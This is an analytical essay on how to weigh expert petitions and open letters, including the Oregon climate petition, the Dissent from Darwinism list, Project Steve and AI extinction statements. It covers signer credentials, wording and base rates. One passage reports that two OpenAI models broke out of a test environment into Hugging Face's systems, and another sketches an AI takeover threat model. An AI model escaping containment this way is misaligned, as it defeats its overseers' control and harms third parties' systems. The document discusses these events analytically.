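Robinson's 1998 review, for example, relied partly on satellite readings that seemed to show the lower atmosphere had cooled slightly since 1979. A chemist who received the review in the mail could have checked that the graph sloped downwards. In August of that year, a few months after the first mailing, Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed in *Nature* that the satellites had been slowly losing height, which made their readings drift towards cooling. Correcting for this changed the trend from a fall of about 0.05°C per decade to a rise of about 0.07°C. Finding the error required knowing how the instruments worked, and even other specialists had missed it for years.

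The defence also applies to both sides. If training in any science is enough to judge evolution, then Hawking, Weinberg and Chu are qualified, and so is every engineer who accepts evolution. An organiser who counts dissenting outsiders must also count those who agree with the specialists.

### Ranking climate scientists by what they had published

William Anderegg, James Prall, Jacob Harold and a colleague used the third measure in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (2010). It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the journal whose format Robinson had copied. They gathered the names of 1,372 climate researchers who had taken a public position. 903 were convinced that human emissions had caused most of the recent warming, and 472 were unconvinced (three people were in both groups). The convinced names came from the contributors to the IPCC's 2007 report on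 the physical science and from four public statements supporting its conclusions. The unconvinced names came from twelve public statements that disputed those conclusions. The unconvinced group was too small to include the whole Oregon list.

Next, Anderegg and colleagues used Google Scholar to count each person's publications on climate, and dropped everyone with fewer than 20. This removed about 80 per cent of the unconvinced but less than 10 per cent of the convinced, leaving 93 unconvinced and 817 convinced researchers. When they ranked these researchers by number of climate publications, the unconvinced made up 2 per cent of the top 50, 3 per cent of the top 100 and 2.5 per cent of the top 200. On average, the convinced researchers had 119 climate publications and the unconvinced had 60. Other scientists had cited the convinced group's leading papers an average of 172 times, against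 105 for the unconvinced group.

Some of this gap comes from how the groups were assembled. The IPCC chooses its authors largely for their research records, while anyone can sign an open letter. A fairer comparison would have used letter-signers on both sides. The result for the top 50 is harder to dismiss, because an unconvinced scientist with several hundred climate papers who had signed any open letter would have ranked near the top.

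A more serious objection is that publication counts may reflect gatekeeping. Editors and reviewers come mostly from the majority, and if they reject papers because they dislike the conclusions, dissenters will have short publication records however good their work is. Critics had some evidence for this. In a 2004 e-mail that became public in 2009, Phil Jones, who ran the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is", but the report cited both.

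Gatekeeping probably explains part of the difference, but I doubt that it explains most of it.

Exclusion from climate journals cannot account for people who never worked on climate. The citation counts also covered papers on every subject, so exclusion from those journals alone would not have produced the gap in citations. Anyone who distrusts publication counts can use degrees instead, since most people earn them before they take a side, but that would again include people who left the field decades ago.

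### How the CAIS statement labels its signers

In October 2024 the Center for AI Safety's page listed 689 names. It labelled 310 (45 per cent) "AI Scientists" and 377 (55 per cent) "Other Notable Figures", and left two unlabelled. AI scientists are more common near the top of the list, where they made up 29 of the first 50 names in January 2026.

By this measure, the statement does far better than the Oregon Petition. Its signers include people who wrote standard AI textbooks and, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out at the launch, the two most cited computer scientists. The signatures of the 310 AI scientists would support a strong existence claim on their own.

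The labels are a rough guide to who works in AI, but a poor guide to who has studied extinction risk. One of the "AI Scientists" is a director of marketing science at Meta. The "Other Notable Figures" include the musician Grimes, but also Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger for more than twenty years, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about it. The same group includes Bruce Schneier, a leading writer on computer security, and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, even though the press release counted Hellman among the statement's three Turing Award winners. Defining experts by their publications on extinction risk would add Yudkowsky and Cotra to the expert group and remove many machine-learning researchers.

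### Who is an expert on AI extinction?

People argue about how to measure expertise on climate and evolution, but they mostly agree on which fields are relevant. They don't agree on which fields are relevant to extinction from AI.

The people who build AI systems are the most likely to know the field. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio argued that scientists at the leading laboratories have unique insight into the most advanced models, and often notice risks months before the public can use those models. According to 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, he was responding to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some specialists have also changed their minds because of what they have seen. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that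 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The signers' credential in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in July 2026, is a job at an AI laboratory. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. They included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Laboratory staff are well placed to know whether such tools exist, because they would use them. But an employer's name does not by itself show that a signer knows the field, because laboratories also employ lawyers and salespeople.

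The case against relying on builders is that they can know how to make a technology without knowing what it will do to society. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than radiologists did. Nine years later American hospitals were short of radiologists, and Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing. He knew a great deal about image recognition, but the prediction also depended on hospitals, regulators, insurers and the rest of a radiologist's job.

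Computer security has a good claim to be relevant too. Shortly before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. 董 reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, blamed that summer's breakouts on weak containment and denied that the models had any inner drive towards autonomy. Judging whether he is right requires knowledge of both security and machine learning.

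The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political predictions from 284 experts over about twenty years and found that specialists were hardly more accurate than experts predicting outside their own subjects. But general forecasting skill has not been enough to predict progress in AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Subject specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups were too cautious, though the specialists were less so.

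Extinction is hard to forecast partly because the forecast combines several questions. One version has four steps: AI systems become more capable than people, their aims differ from their makers', they get past security and obtain the means to kill, and nobody stops them. Suppose a machine-learning researcher puts the first two steps at 80 per cent each, but can say only that each of the last two, given the steps before it, is somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent. The chance of all four is then between 0.6 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) and 52 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). The figures are invented, but they show how an expert on half of the problem can still know very little about the answer.

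Perhaps nobody is an expert on the whole question yet. Climatologists can check their models against later temperatures, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe of this kind and learned from it. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years was not unreasonable, but also that the risk was extremely hard to estimate because people have never made anything that might be cleverer than they are.

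Counting publications would not solve this. Many people who write about AI extinction took up the subject because they were already worried, and people who think the risk is negligible have little reason to spend a career writing about it. A ranking like Anderegg's would therefore favour the worried side. In the climate debate, critics feared instead that the majority was keeping dissenters out of the literature.

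The choice of profession can therefore change the verdict. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for information technology, published a letter from technologists who rejected what its chief executive called "the nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted licensed professionals to build and manage AI. BCS awards professional qualifications in computing, so it had an interest in that proposal, just as laboratory staff have an interest in how governments treat their employers.

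The machine-learning researchers on the CAIS list are still worth listening to. Their knowledge bears directly on how capable the systems may become and how well anyone can control them, and a sceptic would need to explain why so many of them are worried. Their signatures are much weaker evidence about how governments, armies and companies would respond. The philosophers, arms-control officials and pandemic scientists who signed, whom the Center lists as "other", may know more about some of those questions.

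### When anyone can sign

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Hinton, Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The institute invited its newsletter readers to sign, and the total passed 15,000 on the first day.

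In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute's websites gave two different signature totals for its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement's own website showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a list of open letters on the Institute's main website showed 134,015. A gap of more than 60,000 names would be serious in a petition of specialists, but it barely affects this petition's value as evidence about superintelligence, because neither total shows how many of the signers know anything about the subject.

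The signers want the ban to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be developed safely, and "strong public buy-in". The total number of signatures is more relevant to the second condition. Any member of the public is qualified to say whether he or she accepts the project, so Prince Harry's signature counts as much as Hinton's. To assess scientific consensus, a reader would have to look only at the scientists among the names.

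## What did the signers actually agree to?

After identifying the signers who know the field, a reader can then check what they agreed to. People with quite different opinions can sign the same text, so it helps to look for the mildest view that would let someone sign it honestly. Without other evidence, a reader can't assume that any particular signer believed more than that.

### Four claims on one card

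The Oregon Petition is four sentences long. The Texas congressman Ron Paul entered all of it in the Congressional Record in *Global Warming Petition Signed by 31,478 Scientists* (2009). The signers first urge the US government to reject the Kyoto agreement "and any other similar proposals". They then predict that the treaty's limits would harm the environment, hold back science and technology, and "damage the health and welfare of mankind". Next, they state that there is "no convincing scientific evidence" that human emissions are causing, or will soon cause, "catastrophic heating of the Earth's atmosphere and disruption of the Earth's climate". Finally, they state that there is substantial evidence that extra carbon dioxide benefits plants and animals.

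Only the last two sentences are about climate science. The first is a political demand, and the second is a forecast of what would happen if the government ignored that demand. Signers had to accept or refuse the whole card, so an engineer who thought the treaty would ruin American industry might have signed for that reason, with no firm opinion about the climate. Robinson would still have counted that engineer as a scientist who had weighed the evidence.

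A person who accepts human-caused warming could also have signed. To disagree with the third sentence, a reader has to think that the evidence is "convincing", that the heating will be "catastrophic", and that it will come in the "foreseeable future". Someone who expected emissions to warm the planet by two degrees over a century, with moderate damage, might therefore agree with the sentence. To sign, that person would also have to believe that the treaty would do harm and that extra carbon dioxide does some good, but neither belief requires doubting the greenhouse effect.

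The organisers held stronger views than the statement on the card, which was all the signers had agreed to. In his covering letter, Seitz wrote that climate data "do not show that human use of hydrocarbons is harmful". At the 2008 press briefing, according to Science News, Robinson argued that warming raises carbon dioxide levels, rather than the reverse, because oceans release the gas as they warm, much as a fizzy drink does.

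Supporters nevertheless reported the signatures as a judgment on warming itself, although a person can find the evidence for a claim unconvincing without believing the claim is false. The columnist Dennis Avery (2008) described the signers as "man-made warming skeptics". WorldNetDaily (2008) repeated the project's claim that any consensus was against human-caused warming. Paul wrote that many scientists believed "extensive experimental and observational work" had disproved the claims about climate change. Even Science News, which criticized the list, printed a caption saying that the IPCC had irritated some 30,000 scientists by linking carbon dioxide to warming with such certainty.

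Paul was arguing against a 2009 bill that would have capped American emissions and let companies trade permits. "Similar proposals" arguably covers such a bill, so he had some basis for citing the petition. But those who returned their cards in 1998 agreed to oppose "similar proposals" eleven years before they could have read this one.

### Doubting Darwinism without doubting evolution

Signers of the Dissent list agree to two sentences. In the first, they express scepticism about claims that "random mutation and natural selection" can "account for the complexity of life". The second, "Careful examination of the evidence for Darwinian theory should be encouraged," is a recommendation few scientists would oppose for any theory.

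The first sentence is about two mechanisms of evolution, random mutation (chance changes in genes) and natural selection (the tendency of organisms with useful changes to leave more offspring). Signers take no position on the age of the Earth or on common descent, the idea that living things share ancestors. Biologists also accept that other processes matter, including genetic drift (chance changes in how common a gene is) and symbiosis (close partnership between species). TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CA111.1*, part of an online collection of replies to creationist arguments, therefore concludes that "even ardent evolutionists could sign such a statement". Perhaps Darwin could have too, since he did not think natural selection was the only mechanism, as The Panda's Thumb points out.

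In the Discovery Institute's defence, the text fits some of its signers very well. Michael Behe accepts common descent but doubts that mutation and selection could have built the more complicated machinery inside cells. A text that denied common descent would have misrepresented him. ScienceBlog's *Prominent Scientists, National Poll Question Unbalanced Presentation of Evolution* quotes the Institute's president, Bruce Chapman, complaining that Darwinists "stigmatize scientists who question Darwin as 'creationists'". If that worried him, he had a good reason to keep the text narrow.

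NCSE was more suspicious. Skip Evans's *Doubting Darwinism through Creative License*, written soon after the advertisements appeared in 2001, called their wording "very artfully phrased". His best example is the introduction the Institute printed above the names. It quoted spokespeople for the television series *Evolution* as saying that "all known scientific evidence supports [Darwinian] evolution", and added that the scientists listed below disputed this. Evans asked the Institute where the quotation came from, and a staff member could not immediately say. The series' co-producer, the Boston station WGBH, could not find it in anything it had published. An internal memorandum contained almost the same sentence, but without the word "Darwinian".

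The brackets showed readers that the Institute had inserted the word, but the insertion changes the meaning. The original sentence covers all the evidence for evolution, including common ancestry, while the altered one can refer to Darwin's mechanism alone. A scientist could have agreed with the memorandum and still signed the Dissent list, which readers of the advertisement would have thought impossible.

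Evans and his colleagues then asked a sample of the signers whether they accepted the evidence that different species share ancestors, and whether they were convinced that humans and chimpanzees do. One signer had no problem with either idea and said his dissent was mainly about the origin of life, which the theory of evolution doesn't cover. Another accepted that "SOME (perhaps most)" modern species share a recent ancestor, but was less clear about humans and chimpanzees. A third had written elsewhere, "I am not a creationist and have no reason to doubt common descent."

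Evans does not report how many people NCSE contacted or how many rejected common descent, though he expected the signers who worked for creationist ministries to reject it. His interviews therefore support the claim that at least some signers accepted common descent, but they can't show what share did.

Kenneth Chang interviewed signers for The New York Times in 2006 and found very different views among them. Several read the Bible literally and rejected both evolution and the geological evidence that the Earth is billions of years old. Stanley Salthe, the atheist who had signed out of irritation with evolutionary biologists, told Chang that he hadn't known what the Discovery Institute was. He said of the dispute, "it's a plague on both your houses", and did not find intelligent design compelling.

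Bob Davidson, the retired medical professor who felt misled, is harder to classify. Westneat's Seattle Times column *Evolving opinion of one man* (2005) describes him as a kidney specialist and devout Christian who had been looking for people who "believe in a Creator and also believe in science". Red State Rabble's *Intelligent Design Extinction Event* (2005) quotes him as saying that the evidence for evolution was "overwhelming" and that he had not thought the Institute was "about bashing evolution". According to the blog Progress Pond, he found the idea of a theory in crisis "laughable". None of these remarks contradicts the two sentences on the list, so Davidson could have still believed them while being embarrassed by how the Institute used his name.

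The Institute's descriptions of the list went well beyond its text. According to the titles given by TalkOrigins Archive, the Institute announced in 2004 that "Doubts over evolution mount" and in 2005 that new evidence "convinces over 400 scientists that Darwinian evolution is deficient". By 2019, it was describing the signers as expressing scepticism about "the contemporary theory of Darwinian evolution", in a passage quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The Discovery Institute's "Scientific Dissent from Darwinism" not so scientific* (2019).

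The signers had not agreed to any of these descriptions. Being sceptical of a claim is different from believing it is false, and the contemporary theory includes genetic drift and other processes that the text leaves out. Baptist Press was more careful in September 2001. It reported that 100 scientists were "challenging Darwinian evolution", but also quoted the sentence they signed, so readers could judge for themselves.

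### Why a weaker text gets more names

Project Steve's signers agree to much more. In the text reproduced by NCSE, they call evolution "a vital, well-supported, unifying principle of the biological sciences" and say the evidence overwhelmingly favours common ancestry. They acknowledge legitimate debates about the details, but say there is "no serious scientific doubt" that evolution happened or that natural selection is "a major mechanism". They also call it "scientifically inappropriate and pedagogically irresponsible" to bring creationist pseudoscience, including intelligent design, into public school science lessons.

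A scientist named Steve could accept all the biology and still refuse to sign, perhaps because he thought teachers should be free to discuss intelligent design. The phrase "no serious scientific doubt" is also a claim about what other scientists think, which a signer might not feel able to judge.

The same person could sign both evolution lists without contradiction. A biologist who thinks that genetic drift explains much of life's complexity can doubt that mutation and selection are enough, and still call selection "a major mechanism". The Dissent text doesn't mention intelligent design, so its signers can regard it as pseudoscience.

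Each claim an organiser adds to a text gives some people a reason not to sign. Leaving claims out attracts more signers, but readers then learn less from each signature about what the signer believes.

Suppose that, of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10 per cent or more, 400 put it near 1 per cent and want something done, and 500 think it is negligible. If everyone signs the statements they agree with, a statement that the risk is at least 10 per cent would get 100 signatures, and a statement that the risk deserves attention would get 500. The second list would be five times as long, but only one in five of its signers would put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

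The figures are invented. The longer list is evidence of how many researchers want something done, which is a different question from how many expect disaster. That doesn't make it worse evidence, but treating all 500 signers as people who expect disaster would be a mistake.

The more people reject a claim, the more signatures a petition loses by including it. NCSE could use a detailed text because nearly all scientists accept nearly all of it. An organiser whose potential supporters share a general worry but disagree about the details has far more to gain by being brief.

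### Twenty-two words on extinction

Signers of the Center for AI Safety's statement agreed that the world should treat mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority". The sentence puts this risk "alongside" pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

Read literally, the statement commits signers to the view that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing this risk matters a great deal. It doesn't commit them to a probability, a date, a policy, or an account of how AI would kill everyone. "A global priority" could mean one of three priorities or one of thirty. "Alongside" could mean that the risk is as serious as nuclear war, or only that it belongs in the same category.

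Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, and wants to ban the technology, could sign. So could someone who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent this century and wants companies to keep building while governments pay for safety research. The second person could reasonably rank the risk with pandemics, because a 0.1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to eight million deaths, slightly more than the roughly seven million that governments have recorded from COVID-19.

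Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, chose this breadth deliberately. He told The New York Times that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies but shared a general concern (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). A long menu of proposals, he said, "dilutes the message". He gave a similar reason in Fortune, saying that if the statement were longer, "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). He hoped others would then work out the policies.

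These are good reasons if the aim is to show that many experts are worried, but they also mean the list can't show that the experts agree on anything more specific.

Meyer suspected that the heads of AI companies signed because the statement's lack of detail left them free to do as they liked. He also pointed out that Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance, then signed a statement with hardly any. Another signer, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped it might deal with one such problem in time. A person can share that hope without having any idea how likely extinction is.

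Two days after the launch, one signer, the security writer Bruce Schneier, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had taken the statement to mean that AI belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, something to take seriously without panicking. He considered spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

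The headlines had surprised Schneier. The Times said that AI posed a "risk of extinction", and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) used the same phrase. Both headlines are closer to the statement than Schneier's reading is, because a call to mitigate a risk implies that the risk exists. The Times article was more cautious than its headline, saying only that AI "might one day" threaten humanity's existence, but it described the risk as "on a par" with pandemics and nuclear war, which is the stronger reading of the statement's word "alongside". On the whole, journalists reported this statement more accurately than Robinson's supporters reported his petition.

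Schneier reads technical documents closely for a living. If he could miss the most important word in a 22-word sentence, a few of the several hundred other signers probably missed it too, though most may well have meant what they signed.

### The argument over "extinction"

On the day of the launch, a philosopher, a software researcher and a computer scientist criticized the wording in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They began with the phrase "risk of extinction from AI", which they found ambiguous but thought suggested a machine acting on its own. They thought this drew attention away from people who misuse AI, and argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage much sooner.

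They are probably right about what most readers would picture, but the sentence doesn't exclude misuse. If a terrorist used an AI system to design a disease that killed everyone, most people would call that extinction from AI. In the press release, Hendrycks listed malicious use among the immediate risks that industry and governments had to deal with.

Lazar and colleagues also argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. In May 2023 there was still a pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They doubted that AI was equally pressing and thought harms already under way, such as growing inequality and the loss of individual freedom, should come first.

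Hendrycks had partly answered this in the Center for AI Safety's press release, which quoted him as saying that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". A danger can be years away and still be urgent if preparing for it takes years. Extinction would also leave nobody to learn from the mistake, which isn't true of the other harms. This reply explains why someone might put extinction first, but it depends on the risk being large enough to worry about, and the signers had not said how large they thought it was.

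The critics then questioned whether the signers could mean what they said. They argued that executives who believed their current or next systems might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once. But an executive who stopped alone might hand the lead to a less careful competitor, so he could sincerely want every company to slow down together and still refuse to go first. That position is convenient for someone who runs an AI company, but it isn't contradictory. In 2026 Dario Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for the tools to slow AI development internationally, and his signature is consistent with this position.

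Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signers thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Schneier quoted this passage and agreed with it. Other signers did not, including Demis Hassabis, who was already saying that AI might match human abilities within a decade. The statement contains no date, so both men could sign it, and the critics could not tell from the list whether most signers were closer to Schneier's view or to Hassabis's.

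### Signing a letter you disagree with

The pause letter was much longer and more specific. Its signers asked for the six-month halt, described the laboratories as caught in "an out-of-control race", and stated a general principle that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. This principle has no time limit, so a signer who took it literally would want the halt to continue until those conditions were met, which might take far longer than six months.

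For a course in the spring of 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether signers of the letter held similar views (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). They e-mailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early signers from MIT, to request half-hour interviews about the letter and what the signers wanted for AI. People with less time could fill in a form, rating from 1 to 5 how well the letter reflected their own thoughts and whether they believed a halt would happen. The students sent 143 e-mails, received 37 contributions (26 per cent), and spoke to 21 signers.

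Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe any signer had expected one. Only a few shared the letter's focus on threats to humanity's existence. Many were more concerned about problems they could already see coming, such as misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and military uses of AI.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter but "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University, who also signed, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

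They signed because they thought the letter would be useful. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, said it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, who works on robot ethics, wanted to get regulators' attention. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that signers weigh up such a document and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

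If people sign a text when they agree with most of it, readers may learn less about the signers' views from a long text than it seems. Suppose a letter makes ten claims, and people sign if they accept at least six. If every signer accepts the same six, no signer believes the other four. In practice, different signers would accept different claims, but nobody could tell from the signatures which claims had the most support. Project Steve may have the same problem. Its text is specific, but without similar interviews readers can't be sure that every Steve cares about the clause on school lessons.

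The students acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased. MIT was over-represented, and signers with complicated feelings about the letter may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The interviews can't show what proportion of all signers disagreed with the letter, but they do show that several well-qualified people signed it even though they thought its main request was unrealistic or wrong.

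Two of the signers the students interviewed had very different views of the danger. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction was reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4. Vardi told the students, "Doomsday is not upon us." The list of names doesn't show this difference, because each man counts as one signature. The Future of Life Institute could have recorded it by asking people on the web signing form which of the letter's claims they accepted.

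## How many people could have signed?

Even if every name on a list belongs to a real, qualified person who accepts the whole text, the length of the list depends on how many people met the conditions for signing (the base population), what share of them heard of the petition, what share of those agreed with it, and what share of those who agreed took the trouble to sign. Organisers publish the number of names, but rarely the other figures.

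### What a signature count can prove

Reach is the share of the base population that learned of the petition and had a chance to sign it. The signing rate is the share who signed among people whom the petition reached and who agreed with it. The number of valid signatures is then:

**valid signatures = base population × share who agree × reach × signing rate**

Suppose a million people are eligible to sign a petition and 20 per cent of them, or 200,000, agree with the text. The petition reaches a tenth of those who agree, or 20,000 people, and a quarter of those sign, so the list has 5,000 names. A critic who divided the signatures by the number of eligible people would get 0.5 per cent, although 20 per cent agree.

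Dividing signatures by the base population, as the critic does, still gives a lower bound on agreement. The result equals the share who agree, multiplied by reach and by the signing rate. Neither of the last two can be more than 100 per cent, so the result can't be larger than the share who agree. In the example, 5,000 signatures mean that at least 0.5 per cent of the eligible people agree. They set no upper limit on agreement, since anyone who didn't sign may agree too.

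The lower bound holds only for valid signatures. Moshe Vardi signed the pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line, so his signature should not count towards the bound. The formula also needs the petition's reach among people who agree, which may be higher than its reach among others if signers pass it to like-minded colleagues.

### One graduate in 337

In *Scrutinising the 31,000 scientists in the OISM Petition Project*, Brian Angliss (2010) used US Department of Education degree counts to estimate how many people could have signed the Oregon Petition. He added up the degrees that American universities had awarded since the 1970–71 academic year in the fields Robinson accepted, then adjusted the total so that anyone with several degrees counted only once. This gave 10.6 million people.

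The figure of 10.6 million is rough. It leaves out everyone who graduated before 1970, including about 242,000 biology graduates from the previous two decades, many of whom were still alive. It also includes graduates who had since died or left the country. An error of a million or two in either direction would hardly matter, because the petition's 31,487 signatures are only 0.3 per cent of the total, or about one eligible graduate in 337.

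Robinson could not infer from this that dissent was widespread, and his critics could not infer that the other 99.7 per cent disagreed with him. The same number of signatures is compatible with very different levels of agreement, depending on reach and the signing rate:

| Reach | Signing rate | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 10% | 59% |

The response rates in the table are invented, because nobody outside Robinson's institute knows the real ones. The list grew by about 11,400 names between 2007 and 2008. That would be a response rate of 11 per cent if Robinson had sent out 100,000 packets, or 1 per cent if he had sent a million.

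Even if we knew the number of packets, we would still need the number of refusals, which Whittenberger also found missing. Suppose 200,000 packets had gone to graduates chosen at random, and 12,000 signed cards and 8,000 letters of disagreement had come back. At least 6 per cent of recipients would agree and at least 4 per cent would disagree, but the views of the other 90 per cent would be unknown.

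Robert Grumbine, a member of the American Geophysical Union (AGU), wrote in *Petitioning on climate, part 1* (More Grumbine Science, 2008) that he had been getting the mailings "off and on for over a decade" and was sure that the AGU's most distinguished members had received them too. According to Avery's *Over 31,000 U.S. scientists deny man-made global warming* (2008), Robinson also mailed a new copy to his original signers and asked them to recruit other qualified scientists. Some people therefore had several chances to sign. People with a colleague who had already signed were more likely to get a chance, and a chemist with no such colleague may never have seen the card.

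Grumbine made his own estimates of the share of engineers and of medical professionals who had signed. He had read that an unemployment rate of 6 per cent meant 120,000 engineers out of work, which implied about 2 million engineers in all. He counted 15,814 engineers among the signers, or 0.8 per cent of that total. For doctors and vets, he found 3,069 signers out of at least 862,000, or about 0.36 per cent.

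Grumbine thought that if engineers felt strongly about the treaty, at least half of them should have signed. That seems far too much to expect of a postal petition. When two MIT students wrote to people who had cared enough to sign the pause letter, only 26 per cent replied. Grumbine was right that 31,000 is not a large number for such a big group, but one would expect only a small share of eligible people to sign most petitions, even those that most of them support.

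### Three answers for physicists

In 2015 Scholars and Rogues, the blog for which Angliss writes, redid the comparison with newer data. Counting degrees from 1970 to 2013 brought the signers' share down to 0.25 per cent. *Federal employment data also shows OISM's climate change-denying Petition Project* then compared the signers with the 7.2 million people employed in the petition's chosen fields in 2013. The signers came to 0.44 per cent of that number, or 0.41 per cent after adding about half a million college teachers.

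The count of employed people leaves out some of those who could have signed. Robinson asked for a degree but didn't require a job, so retired scientists and graduates who had changed careers could sign too. The blog itself found that many of the signers it could trace had retired.

For some fields, the choice of denominator changes the result greatly. Signers with physics degrees amounted to 14 per cent of the people the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted as physicists. The Bureau counts physics professors as teachers, and adding 14,160 of them cut the signers' share to 7.6 per cent. The blog's figures for physics degrees since 1970 imply a share of only about 1.6 per cent. Only this lowest figure fits the petition's rules, because the many physics graduates who go into engineering, finance or software could also have signed.

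The blog also found that chemical engineers were more than five times as likely to have signed as mechanical engineers. It suggested that chemical engineers had more to lose, because many of them work in industries that turn fossil fuels into other products. That may be right, but the formula allows two other explanations. The petition may have reached a larger share of chemical engineers, since Robinson was a chemist and signers recruited their colleagues. Or the chemical engineers who agreed with it may have been more willing to sign.

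### Members of professional societies

In 2010 Angliss also compared the number of signers with the membership of scientific societies, to estimate what share of working specialists had signed. The petition's 341 meteorologists were equal to 2.4 per cent of the American Meteorological Society's more than 14,000 members, and its 152 atmospheric scientists were equal to 2.1 per cent of the 7,200 American Geophysical Union members in that field.

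These societies have members all over the world, whereas Robinson wrote only to Americans. Scholars and Rogues' *The OISM's climate change-denying Petition Project is a small percentage* (2015) corrected this for most of them. Three societies supplied their American membership by e-mail, and the blog estimated the AGU's from its published demographics. For the American Chemical Society it had only the worldwide total. The results were higher than in 2010:

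| Society | If every signer in the field were a member | After the blog's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| American Meteorological Society | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| American Geophysical Union | 7.5% | 1.5–4.5% |
| American Physical Society | 10.5% | about 2% |
| American Chemical Society | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The middle column depends on the assumption that every signer belongs to a society, which is certainly false, since many scientists belong to none. The blog adjusted for this by assuming that signers join societies at the same rate as others in their field. For example, the American Meteorological Society had about half as many professional members as there were people working in the field, so the blog assumed that half of the signers were members.

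The number of society members cancels out in this adjustment, because dividing signers by members and then multiplying by members as a share of the workforce gives signers as a share of the workforce. The right-hand column therefore contains shares of workers or graduates, and nobody knows how many members of these societies signed. Finding out would require matching the signers' names to membership records, which is very hard with a list that omits employers.

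A survey the blog cites suggests the signatures understated dissent among meteorologists. About 9 per cent of the American Meteorological Society's professional members who responded thought climate change was mostly natural or not happening, roughly three times the blog's adjusted figure.

### The ten million members who weren't

Angliss made a much larger mistake in 2010 when he wrote that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had more than 10 million members. A poll had found that 84 per cent of members thought human activity was causing global warming, so he calculated that 8.4 million scientists agreed, compared with 13,245 signers whom he accepted as scientists.

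AAAS had nearly 120,000 members in 2009. The 10 million figure is the total membership of its 262 affiliated societies and academies (AAAS 2009). AAAS's *Working to Advance Science, Engineering and Innovation Throughout the World* (2018) still put the individual membership at just over 120,000. Angliss probably confused the two figures. Eighty-four per cent of 120,000 is about 100,000 people. That is still more than seven times 13,245, but he had put it at more than 600 times.

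The comparison would be unfair even with the correct membership. Angliss used a poll to estimate how many AAAS members agreed with him, including those who would never sign anything. For the other side, he counted only people who had sent in a card. He could have compared two polls or two lists of signatures.

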